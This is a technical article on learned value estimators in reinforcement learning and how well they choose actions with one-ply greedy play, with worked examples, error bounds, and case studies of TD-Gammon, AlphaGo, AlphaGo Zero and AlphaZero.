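# Learned value estimators that act without explicit lookahead

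## What a value estimator is and how it can choose an action

A value estimator, or evaluator, is a trained function that takes a description of a situation and predicts how things will turn out from there. In chess, the situation is a position and the prediction is usually the chance of winning. For a robot arm, the prediction might be the chance that the arm ends up holding a cup. Value estimators belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses rewards to improve its behaviour, and many of the best-known game-playing programs contain one.

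Engineers usually use the evaluator to support another part of a system. In a chess program, it scores the positions at the ends of the lines that a search procedure explores, and in much of modern training, it grades the actions chosen by a separate network. But a program can also choose actions with little more than an evaluator, by scoring each available option and taking the best. Researchers have measured how well this works in backgammon, Go, chess and Atari programs, in robots and in language models. The results also bear on the more speculative question of whether a neural network could build a search procedure inside itself piece by piece, with the evaluator as one of the early pieces.

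### States, actions and values

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) starts with it to study how robots and virtual characters can learn to act. A state, s, describes everything about the current situation that is relevant to the future. An action, a, is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which may be zero, and moves to a new state. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each available action in each state.

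In a small example game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The state is the number of counters left for the player about to move, who has at most two actions. The only reward comes at the end, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the expected outcome is the chance of winning.

The state value, V(s), is the expected outcome from state s if play continues in a given way:

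V(s) = E[outcome | start in s, then follow π]

A pile's value depends on how both players play. Suppose both move at random. With one counter left, the mover wins, so V(1) = 1. With two left, the mover takes both half the time and wins, and otherwise leaves one for the opponent and loses, so V(2) = 0.5. With three left, the mover wins half the time after taking one and never after taking two, so V(3) is the average of 0.5 and 0, or 0.25. Under perfect play, the mover loses from any multiple of three and wins from every other pile, because a player who can leave a multiple of three every turn always takes the last counter.

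| Counters left | V(s), both players random | V(s), both players perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.563 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.406 | 0 |

The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected outcome from state s if the player takes action a first and play then continues as before. From four counters, with random play afterwards, taking one leaves the opponent a pile of three, and the mover wins with probability 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Taking two leaves a pile of two and a chance of 0.5. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, and the advantage is the difference between an action and that average:

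V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

In the pile of four, V is 0.625, so the advantage is +0.125 for taking one and −0.125 for taking two. V* and Q* denote the values under the best possible policy.

For six piles a table will do. Chess has far too many positions for a table, so engineers use a neural network whose weights they adjust until its outputs fit the training data, and they rely on it to give sensible numbers for positions it has never met. They can train it towards the final results of games. Alternatively they can use temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. The size of the correction depends on the TD error,

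δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. *Actor-critic* methods use this one number twice. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the algorithm, δ corrects the value estimator (the critic), and it also changes the policy (the actor), making an action more likely after a positive δ and less likely after a negative one. The classical proof that this converges needs the critic to learn faster than the actor. The critic in such a system scores actions and never picks one. Critic and actor may be separate networks, or they may be two output layers on one shared network, a value head that predicts the outcome and a policy head that gives the move probabilities.

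### From a score to a move

A state value cannot choose an action by itself. Someone who knows only that a pile of four is worth 0.625 has no way to tell whether to take one counter or two. To get a move out of V, a program also needs a transition model, meaning anything that supplies the state that follows each action, and a selection rule that turns scores into a choice. In board games the rules serve as the transition model. A robot would need a learned predictor or a simulator. With both in place the program can play greedily:

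choose the a that maximises r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. This is the definition that Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, use for a greedy policy. In a two-player game the sign flips, since the next position belongs to the opponent, and the program picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. From four counters it compares V(3) = 0.25 with V(2) = 0.5 and takes one.

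With action values, a program needs only the selection rule to choose an action. When four counters remain, it compares Q(4, take one) with Q(4, take two) and chooses the action with the higher value. It doesn't need the next state, because the learned values already account for each action's consequences. The drawback is that there is more to learn. Taking one counter from five and taking two from six both leave four, so a state evaluator needs only one value for both moves, while an action-value function needs accurate values for both Q(5, take one) and Q(6, take two).

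Scoring the position after each legal move once and playing the move with the best score is one-ply greedy play, which is a search of depth one (a ply is one move by one player). In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) calls this rule one-step lookahead and generalises it to ℓ steps. The program finds the best sequence of ℓ actions, using the evaluator to stand in for everything after the last one, then carries out only the first action. He also points out that an ℓ-step lookahead is a one-step lookahead in which the result of an (ℓ − 1)-step calculation replaces the evaluator. This series has no natural break, so anyone who wants to speak of play "without search" has to choose the depth at which search begins.

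Here, "search" means the explicit exploration of sequences of future actions by a program outside the network. One-ply greedy play does not count as search because the program evaluates each legal move once and never examines a reply, so any foresight beyond the next position has to come from the evaluator. One-ply play still gets outside help from a correct transition model, whereas a network that outputs action values or move probabilities directly does not. The network may also perform learned look-ahead, which is computation about future moves during an ordinary forward pass. Switching off the outside search does not rule this out, and an evaluator can support good one-ply play whether it does a great deal of learned look-ahead or none.

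### Ordering and accuracy

A program that picks the highest-scoring option uses only the ordering of the scores. Suppose a position has three legal moves whose true win chances are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40. If an evaluator adds 0.20 to each, giving 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, the program still plays the best move. If another evaluator gives 0.57, 0.58 and 0.40, the program plays the second-best move, even though this evaluator's mean squared error is only 0.0006, compared with 0.04 for the first. Training usually minimises something like squared error, so a lower training error does not guarantee a better move.

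*Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration and Application to the Game of Tetris* (2007) bounds the loss of a greedy policy, once the training procedure's value estimates have settled, in terms of the span of the approximation error, a measure that doesn't change when the same constant is added to every value. Other distortions are also harmless if they preserve the order of the values and nothing random happens between the move and the position the program scores. If something random does happen, the program has to average over the possible positions, and averaging distorted values can change which move ranks highest. For example, a certain 0.5 is worse than an even gamble between 0.9 and 0.2, which averages 0.55. But if the evaluator returns the square roots of the true chances, the certain option scores 0.707 and the gamble 0.698, so the program chooses the worse option.

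Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* relates the accuracy an evaluator needs to the action gap, the difference in true value between the best action and the alternative. Once the error is below half the gap, the greedy choice is right, and further accuracy in that state doesn't change the choice. In the example above, the gap between the two best moves is 0.05, so errors under 0.025 are safe and an error of 0.03 may not be. If the gap is very small, the program may well choose wrongly, but it then loses very little value.

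Farahmand wanted to explain why agents often play almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. As an example, he used value iteration, which improves the estimates in repeated sweeps, to solve a walk along a chain of 500 states with a discount of γ = 0.95. After k sweeps, the error in the values had shrunk roughly in proportion to γ^k, and the loss from acting on them roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85k). If those rates held exactly, fifty sweeps would reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to under 1%. His theorem bounds the loss by a constant times the error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ is larger when near-ties between action values are rarer. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. He proved the theorem only for problems with two actions, whereas a chess position commonly offers about thirty, several of which may be close in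 value.

In the counter game, the random-play values in the table are bad forecasts of perfect play. They give a pile of three 0.25 when the true value is 0, and a pile of two 0.5 when the true value is 1. Yet a player who acts greedily on them makes no mistake with any pile up to thirteen. The values get closer together as the pile grows, and at fourteen counters they are 0.5056 for taking one and 0.5054 for taking two. The greedy player takes one, although taking two is correct, and a perfect opponent wins from there. In Farahmand's argument, the damage is limited when the true values of the actions are close, but here one move wins and the other loses.

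### How much greedy play can lose

Singh and Yee asked whether small errors in a value function could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Their answer, which tightens a result that they credit to a 1987 book by Bertsekas, is that they cannot. If V̂ differs from V* by at most ε in every state, and the agent acts greedily on V̂ with discount γ, then in no state does it lose more than

2γε / (1 − γ)

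compared with the best possible policy.

Suppose the greedy agent's largest loss, L, occurs in a state where the best action is a and the agent takes b. Action b looked at least as good as a under V̂, and each action's estimated value can be off by at most γε, so b is worse than a by at most 2γε if best play follows. But the agent keeps acting greedily after b, and can lose up to L again from the next state, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). The same argument covers two variants. If the agent also has the immediate rewards wrong by up to α, the numerator becomes 2γε + 2α. If it acts on action values with an error of at most ε, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), which is slightly worse because the error in the current choice is not discounted.

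With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 9.9. This is informative in a task with rewards of up to 1 at every step, where totals can reach 100, but not in a game whose outcome lies between 0 and 1, where the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1 at this discount, the evaluator would have to be accurate to within about 0.0005 in every position, including positions that no sensible player ever reaches. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts the amplification factor at 198 for the same discount and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite".

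Nobody can compute the bound for a real game, because ε depends on V*, which is unknown. Singh and Yee offer a substitute that uses only the largest mismatch between V̂ and its own one-step update, but this introduces another factor of 1/(1 − γ), making the total multiplier close to twenty thousand at γ = 0.99. They also warn that a small loss in value can mean complete failure at the task. With a discount of 0.9 and a goal fifty steps away, reaching the goal is worth only about 0.005 more than never reaching it.

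The theorem as stated doesn't cover most board games, because they have no discount and end after a limited number of moves. Mastin and Jaillet note that similar bounds exist for undiscounted problems of fixed length. In those problems, each greedy move can lose up to 2ε in value, so with ε = 0.05, ten moves can lose as much as the full difference between a certain win and a certain loss.

Bertsekas is much more hopeful about greedy play, but he attributes less of its strength to the evaluator. He shows that one-step lookahead amounts to one step of Newton's method, the standard technique for solving equations by repeated linear approximation, applied to the equation that defines the optimal values. Near the solution, a Newton step greatly reduces the error, so the resulting play can be far better than the evaluator behind it. His simplest case is a controller that pushes a single number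 towards zero and is penalized for both the distance and the push. With all the constants set to 1, the true cost coefficient is about 1.618. If the controller uses an estimate of 1, which is 38% too low, its actual cost is 1.667, only 3% above the best possible. An estimate of 3, which is 85% too high, leads to the same cost. With an estimate of 0, the controller never pushes, and its cost grows without limit. The benefit holds only within a certain region around the right answer, and no one can tell from the theory whether a given chess network lies inside it.

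Deeper lookahead widens that region. In problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1, a long enough lookahead plays optimally no matter how bad the evaluator is. We can therefore learn little about an evaluator from the strength of a program that searches deeply. Bertsekas thinks AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, succeeded mainly because of its long lookahead, and that the trained network contributed less. In theory, one-ply play could be anything from nearly perfect to bad enough to lose winnable games, and the only way to find out is to switch the search off and count results. Game results are usually converted to Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

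### Evaluators before search

A working search needs a transition model to produce future situations, an evaluator to score them and a selection rule to turn the scores into a choice. A programmer can write these parts in any order, even if one is useless until the others are ready. Gradient training changes each weight in whatever direction lowers the loss now, so an evaluator can develop first if it lowers the loss without the other parts. If it were useless without them, training would not favor building it in advance, and a network could acquire an internal search only if several parts began working at about the same time. Published arguments about learned search depend partly on which of these is true.

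Training can reward an evaluator in two senses. The loss may include a term for the predictions themselves, as when engineers fit a critic or a value head to the results of games, and training then builds an evaluator whether or not any action depends on it. Or the loss may depend only on behaviour, in which case training favours an evaluator only to the extent that its output improves the actions. A chess program with an accurate value head shows that networks can learn to evaluate when trained to, but leaves open whether a network trained only to choose moves would do so. Strong one-ply play is closer to the second case, because it shows that evaluation can improve choices without a deeper tree. But a one-ply program gets the next positions from the rules of the game, whereas a network acting alone would have to produce something equivalent itself or learn to score its actions directly.

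## TD-Gammon: an evaluator with one-step move selection

IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro developed the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s. In both training and matches, its first versions used a small neural network to rate the position after each legal move, then played the move with the best rating. They looked no further ahead, so almost all of the program's skill had to come from the network.

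In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 checkers each in opposite directions around a track of 24 spaces. A player can hit a lone opposing checker and send it back to the start, or form a barrier that the opponent struggles to pass. An ordinary win earns one point. A gammon, a win before the opponent has taken any checkers off the board, earns two. Players can raise the stakes with a doubling cube. A position's equity is the expected number of points from it.

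### The network and its training

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the first networks received only the number of checkers of each colour at each location, coded in just under 200 inputs. These fed a layer of up to 40 hidden units, and four outputs estimated the chances of an ordinary win or a gammon for White and for Black. If the outputs are 0.45 and 0.15 for White and 0.30 and 0.10 for Black, White's equity is 0.45 + 2 × 0.15 − 0.30 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.25 points.

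After each move of a training game, the TD(λ) algorithm changes the weights by

w[t+1] − w[t] = α (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k]

with the sum running from k = 1 to t. Here w stands for the weights, Y[t] is the network's estimate at step t, α is a small learning rate, and ∇Y[k] is the change in weights that raises the estimate at step k fastest. The first bracket is the TD error with no discount and no reward before the end. If the estimate goes up from one position to the next, the update raises the earlier estimates as well. With λ = 0 it corrects only the latest one, and with λ = 1 it corrects all of them at full strength. With λ = 0.7, an estimate from three steps back gets about a third of the full correction. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

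The network played both sides of its training games. A player typically has about 20 legal moves after a roll, and the network scored the position that each would produce. Because the player rolls before moving, every legal move leads to one definite position. The program didn't explicitly average over the opponent's possible next rolls, so the network had to learn that average as part of each position's value.

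The networks started with random weights, so they played randomly at first, and their early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 for competent players. Within a few thousand games, they had learned to hit the opponent, play safe and build new points. The best of these early networks had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on experts' recorded games. For version 1.0, he added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, such as the strength of a blockade and the chance of being hit, and the program then surpassed every earlier one. The evaluator in the famous versions therefore contains some human knowledge of backgammon, but it learned how to use that knowledge from its own games.

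### Results against experts

Versions 1.0 and 2.1 had 80 hidden units, and version 3.1 had 160. From version 2.0 onwards, Tesauro added a deeper search during play.

| Version | Year | Training games | Move selection | Result against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1991 | 300,000 | One-ply | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 1992 | 800,000 | Two-ply | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1993 | 1.5 million | Two-ply | Lost 1 point in 40 games |
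| 3.1 | 1998 | Over 6 million | Three-ply | Lost 8 points in 100 games |

TD-Gammon 1.0, which did not search beyond the next position, lost about a quarter of a point per game to three leading players. One of them, the former world champion Bill Robertie, estimated its true deficit at 0.2 to 0.25 points and thought it would have a decent chance in regional open tournaments. Most commercial programs of the time would have lost more than a point per game.

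These matches are too short to rank the versions, because luck with the dice outweighs small differences in skill. In 1998, version 3.1 lost 32 points through one bad double in a match that it lost by 8. The table also doesn't separate the effect of search from that of training, since version 2.0 had more of both than version 1.0. Comparing versions 2.1 and 3.0 isolates search better, because they had the same number of hidden units and training games, but version 3.0 searched three plies. Its estimated gain was 0.07 to 0.08 points per game.

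### What deeper search added

Tesauro and Galperin (2025) give a more precise measure in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, first published in 1996. They collected about 800 test positions and graded every legal move by a rollout, which means playing the position to the end many times with different dice and averaging the results. A player's score is the average equity it loses per move.

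| Player | Points lost per move |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 |
| Simple linear evaluator, one-ply | 0.040 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, one-ply | 0.0120 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, two-ply | 0.00843 |
| Best humans (estimate) | 0.005 to 0.006 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 with short rollouts | 0.00181 |

Replacing random moves with one-ply play using the trained network removes more than 96% of the loss. Searching a second ply removes 30% of what remains. In the two-ply search, the program drops the unpromising moves, then for each remaining move it finds the best reply to each of the opponent's 21 possible rolls and averages the results. Short rollouts, which play seven steps and then use the network's estimate, reduce the one-ply loss by a factor of 6.6. Tesauro and Galperin are somewhat suspicious of the 6.6 figure because the test was scored with the same network that played the rollouts.

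With about 25 decisions per game, TD-Gammon's one-ply play would lose roughly 0.30 points per game compared with perfect play, while the best humans would lose 0.13 to 0.15. The program's deficit against the best humans is a little smaller than Robertie estimated for version 1.0, which had trained on a fifth as many games. Tesauro (2002), in *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets*, concludes that the network's positional judgement without lookahead rivals that of human experts, and that the program surpasses the best humans with a shallow search.

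TD-Gammon's weaknesses were mostly in positions where a player can calculate the best move. Kit Woolsey, one of the top players of the time, analysed dozens of its games and thought it evaluated complicated positions far better than he did, but he could often beat it by calculation in technical endings. Tesauro expected a three-ply search to eliminate many of those errors.

GNU Backgammon, a modern free program, also relies on neural networks. Its developers number search depths from zero, so its 0-ply setting is one-ply greedy play. Backgammon Galaxy, which runs an online playing site, compared the program's equity estimates with deep rollouts by the rival program Extreme Gammon in 1,721 positions where users had blundered. The average error was 0.085 points at 0-ply, 0.065 at 1-ply, 0.052 at 2-ply and 0.043 at 4-ply, so four extra plies roughly halved it. Backgammon Galaxy measured the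 accuracy of the estimates, not the quality of the moves, and it notes that an engine may pick the right move despite a poor estimate.

*Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* reports a 2010 study by Michael Depreli, who rolled out 4,903 decisions on which programs disagreed, taken from a 500-game series. GNU Backgammon lost a total of 33.2 points through errors in moving checkers at 2-ply, 29.3 at 3-ply and 21.6 at 4-ply. But its errors with the doubling cube rose almost twofold from 2-ply to 3-ply, which made 3-ply worse overall than 2-ply.

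Michael Depreli did not include the 0-ply setting in that study, but he had compared it with 1-ply in an earlier mailing-list post, *0-Ply Vs 1-Ply Money Sessions Analysed By Snowie 4* (2003). GNU Backgammon's own 2-ply analysis found that the two settings made checker errors of very similar size. The rival program Snowie 4 rated 1-ply as stronger at moving checkers and 0-ply as better at doubling. The extra ply probably improved move choice, but by so little that the result depended on which program analysed the games.

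### Why one step goes so far

TD-Gammon's equity estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the candidate moves in a position often differ by only about a hundredth. According to Tesauro, the network could still rank the moves because its errors were shared. The candidates all result from small changes to the same position, so the network receives similar inputs and overrates or underrates them by nearly the same amount. This leaves their order intact, as in the earlier example of an evaluator that adds a constant to every score.

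The network picks the better of two moves more reliably when its errors on the resulting positions are mostly shared. Suppose the moves differ in value by 0.01 and the network's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the network picks the better move only 53% of the time. If the two positions share most of the error, and the part particular to each has a standard deviation of only 0.005, it picks the better move 92% of the time.

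Bertsekas's account in terms of Newton's method makes a more general point about the single step. The optimal values satisfy Bellman's equation, V = TV, where

(TV)(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

For a fixed policy μ, the maximum disappears and the equation becomes V = T_μV, a linear equation whose solution is the value of playing μ from then on. Let μ be the greedy policy for an estimate V̂. Then T_μV̂ = TV̂, because μ picks the actions that achieve the maximum. Everywhere else T_μV is no larger than TV, so it is tangent to TV at V̂. A Newton step replaces TV with this tangent and solves the resulting linear equation, which gives the value of the greedy policy. A greedy player's actual results are therefore one Newton step better than the estimates it plays from, without anyone having to compute that step.

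Near the solution, a Newton step roughly squares the error. In Bertsekas's controller example, improving the estimate from 1 to 1.5 makes its error about five times smaller and the resulting loss almost fifty times smaller. In backgammon the opponent also chooses moves, so the argument applies directly only if the opponent's policy stays fixed. The argument also doesn't establish that errors of a tenth of a point are small enough to benefit from this effect. Tesauro's point about shared errors is still needed for that.

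Tesauro and Galperin's rollouts provide a partial check. A full rollout estimates the value of the player's own policy, so choosing the move with the best estimate is one step of policy iteration, which is also a Newton step. They noticed that stronger players tended to gain more. The loss fell by a factor of 2.5 for the random player, 3 to 4 for the linear evaluators, and 6.6 for TD-Gammon with short rollouts. They suggest this could reflect the faster-than-linear convergence of policy iteration. The trend is much weaker than squaring the error would produce, though. TD-Gammon's initial loss was about 27 times smaller than the random player's, so squaring would have made its improvement factor about 27 times larger, but it was less than three times larger.

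### Is the credit due to the game?

Backgammon suits this kind of learning unusually well. Tesauro points out that the dice take self-play into a wide range of positions, whereas self-play in a game without chance can settle into a narrow and poor style. The dice, together with the rule that checkers move only forwards unless hit, ensure that even random games end, so the network always receives a result to learn from. The dice also smooth the function the network has to learn, because a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the winning chances only a little. In chess, a position is won, drawn or lost under perfect play, and moving one pawn can change the result.

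The network could also start by learning a simple function that adds up fixed values for checkers at particular points. Using this function, it already played better than a typical human beginner. It later learned that the value of a point depends on where the other checkers are. Tesauro guessed that such a start would be much less useful in chess and Go, where a piece's worth depends more on its relation to other pieces.

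In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) argued that TD-Gammon's success was due mostly to the game and self-play, and little to TD learning. They took a network with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all initially zero, and trained it without gradients or predictions. In each generation, they created a challenger by adding random noise to the current champion's weights, then had the two play pairs of games with the same dice. If the challenger won clearly enough, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards it. After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best network won about 45%. They believed that Tesauro's 1992 networks were at a similar level.

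Their explanation is that a backgammon game stays open for a long time. When they played out positions from their network's own games, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides' checkers were still in contact. An early mistake therefore seldom decides the game, and there is nearly always something to learn from the next move. Self-play also helps by supplying an equally strong opponent. Networks that trained against a fixed opponent learned more slowly when it was too strong and levelled off when it was too weak.

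Tesauro (1998) replied to Pollack and Blair in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by testing his 1992 networks against Pubeval under the same conditions they had used. His networks won 50.7% of 10,000 games with 10 hidden units, 55.7% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. He calculated that the gap between his 20-unit network and theirs was worth 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his best network won 41%. Its weights were still so small when it stopped improving that it was effectively a linear function. He therefore proposed that random mutation had found only the simple, additive part of the evaluation, while TD learning had also found the part that depends on context.

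Tesauro's figures refute the claim of similar skill but are compatible with Pollack and Blair's broader point, since a crude method did produce a competent player in this game. Pollack and Blair kept only the changes that won games, and their network learned to rank positions without ever being trained to predict a result. But the network only had to score positions, because the surrounding program listed the legal moves, gave it each resulting position and played the move that led to the highest score.

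## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with their search switched off

TD-Gammon used a single network to score positions and a simple rule to turn the scores into moves. DeepMind's programs for Go and chess have both an evaluator that scores positions and a policy that proposes moves, and they run a large search that uses both. With the search off, either one can choose the moves. DeepMind's two main Go papers rate only the policy on its own, so the evidence on choosing moves by evaluating positions one ply ahead comes from chess.

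In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess. Before 2016, many researchers thought a good evaluator for Go was infeasible, and the strongest programs judged a position by playing out many quick games from it.

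### AlphaGo's separate value network

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo's networks one after another. The first, a policy network, learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million positions and predicted their moves 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, making its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The improved policy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

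Only then did they train the value network. Its target was z, the result of a game in which the improved policy played both sides, with +1 for a win by the player to move and −1 for a loss. Each update moved the output v(s) towards that result:

Δθ ∝ (z − v(s)) ∂v(s)/∂θ

where θ stands for the network's weights. Unlike TD-Gammon's training, this makes no use of the estimate for the next position. The network learns the value of a position under one particular policy, which need not be its value under perfect play.

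The AlphaGo team first trained the value network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated more than 30 million games and kept one position from each. In each game, the human-imitating policy played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the improved policy played the rest. The position after the random move became the training example. With this data, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions. A single run of the value network was then nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts by the improved policy, and used 15,000 times less computation.

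In a match, AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation started at the current position and worked down the tree, preferring moves with a high average result so far plus a bonus. The bonus was larger for moves that the policy network considered likely, and it shrank as the search tried them more often. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a fast, crude policy played the game to the end. It then included this number in the running average of every move on the path. After the last simulation, it played the move it had tried most often. The policy network trained to imitate humans worked better in this search than the stronger policy network. The team thought this was presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

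Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament among versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Each version had five seconds per move.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Tree search | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1655 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 1517 |
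| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1457 |

The only AlphaGo version that didn't search took its moves directly from the human-imitating policy and was rated 1517. On the same scale, Pachi was rated 1298 and Crazy Stone, the best commercial program, 1929. The version rated 1655 had only the value network, but it still built a search tree, with move probabilities from a simpler policy based on small patterns of stones. A one-ply player with the same value network would probably have been weaker, but the tournament did not include one. The paper does show the value network's scores for the available moves in one position from an informal game.

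In the table, adding the value network to the version with the policy network and rollouts raised the rating by 474 points. But this gain measures how well the value network complements the other parts. A network's estimates could be very useful when averaged over thousands of positions, yet not rank 250 sibling positions accurately enough to choose moves without search.

### One network with two heads

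AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced AlphaGo's two networks with a single one that has a policy head and a value head. The network takes the current board and the previous seven as input, and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result. The heads share all but the last few layers.

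The network starts with random weights and plays against itself. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations of tree search, then records π, which gives each move a probability based on how many simulations tried it. When the game ends, it records the winner, z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term trains the value head to predict the result of the game. The sum over moves is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the policy head's probabilities match the search's. The last term penalises large weights.

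Suppose 1,200 of the simulations tried move A, 300 tried B and 100 tried C, so that π is 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. The policy head had given 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the value head had given 0.4, and the player went on to win. The value term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The policy term is 0.87, and its minimum for this π is 0.70. The update raises v and shifts probability from B and C to A. The policy head therefore learns directly from the search, while the value head learns from the results of games in which both sides search.

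The search itself is simpler than AlphaGo's, because it has no rollouts. For each move a from a position s, the program stores the number of visits N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) of the positions found beneath it, and the policy head's probability P(s,a). At each step down the tree, a simulation takes the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + k P(s,a) √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the sum runs over all the moves b from s and the constant k sets how much the search explores. With k = 1 and 100 earlier visits, a move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.5 and 75 visits scores 0.166. A move with Q = 0.06, P = 0.3 and 25 visits scores 0.175, so the next simulation tries it despite its lower average.

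When a simulation reaches a new position, the program runs the network once. The policy head supplies P for the moves from there, and v goes into the average of every move on the path. The policy head mainly affects which moves the search tries first. Every number the search averages comes from the value head, except when a game ends inside the tree and the rules give the result.

The value head also seems to benefit from sharing a network with the policy head. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games, combining the two heads in one network made move prediction slightly less accurate but reduced the error in predicted results. The combined network also added about 600 Elo points to the program's strength with search, partly because running one network takes less computation than running two.

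AlphaZero uses the same loss and nearly the same search for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) counts a draw as an outcome of z = 0, so the value estimate v predicts the expected outcome rather than the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best network so far, and a new network had to win 55% of its test games to replace it, whereas AlphaZero always uses the latest weights. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

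### Strength without search

In Go, the raw network of AlphaGo Zero, which plays whichever move its policy head gives the highest probability, reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The complete program, with five seconds per move, reached 5,185. The raw network was only 89 points behind the AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which used 176 graphics processors for its search. The gap of 2,130 points to the complete program would mean that the raw network scores about one point in 200,000 games, though no one can check an Elo scale over such a distance. The value head doesn't affect the raw network's moves, so 3,055 is the rating of a policy that learned to imitate a search.

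Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured AlphaZero's value head on its own in chess, to compare it with networks they had trained to predict win chances (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). They used a 2020 version of AlphaZero, whose network has 27.6 million parameters and learned from 44 million games. The value-only player is greedy at one ply, meaning that it evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best value.

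| AlphaZero player | Network use per move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy head alone | One evaluation | 1777 ± 25 | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| Value head alone, one-ply | One evaluation per legal move | 1992 ± 19 | 82.0% | 127 ms |
| Both heads with search | 400 simulations | 2470 ± 16 | 95.6% | 293 ms |

The value head is rated 215 points above the policy head, which gives it an expected score of about 78% against the policy. The program with search is rated another 478 points higher, for an expected score of about 94% against the value head. One-ply play with the value head thus closes a little under a third of the rating gap between the policy alone and the program with search. It does better on puzzles, where the player must find every move of the solution, failing on 18% of them compared with 44% for the policy.

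The comparison somewhat favours the value head. The value-only player runs the network about 30 times as often and uses the rules of chess to get the exact position that each move produces, while the policy head has to judge all the moves from the current position in one pass. The value head of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, was also rated above its policy head in the tournament, at 2418 to 2292.

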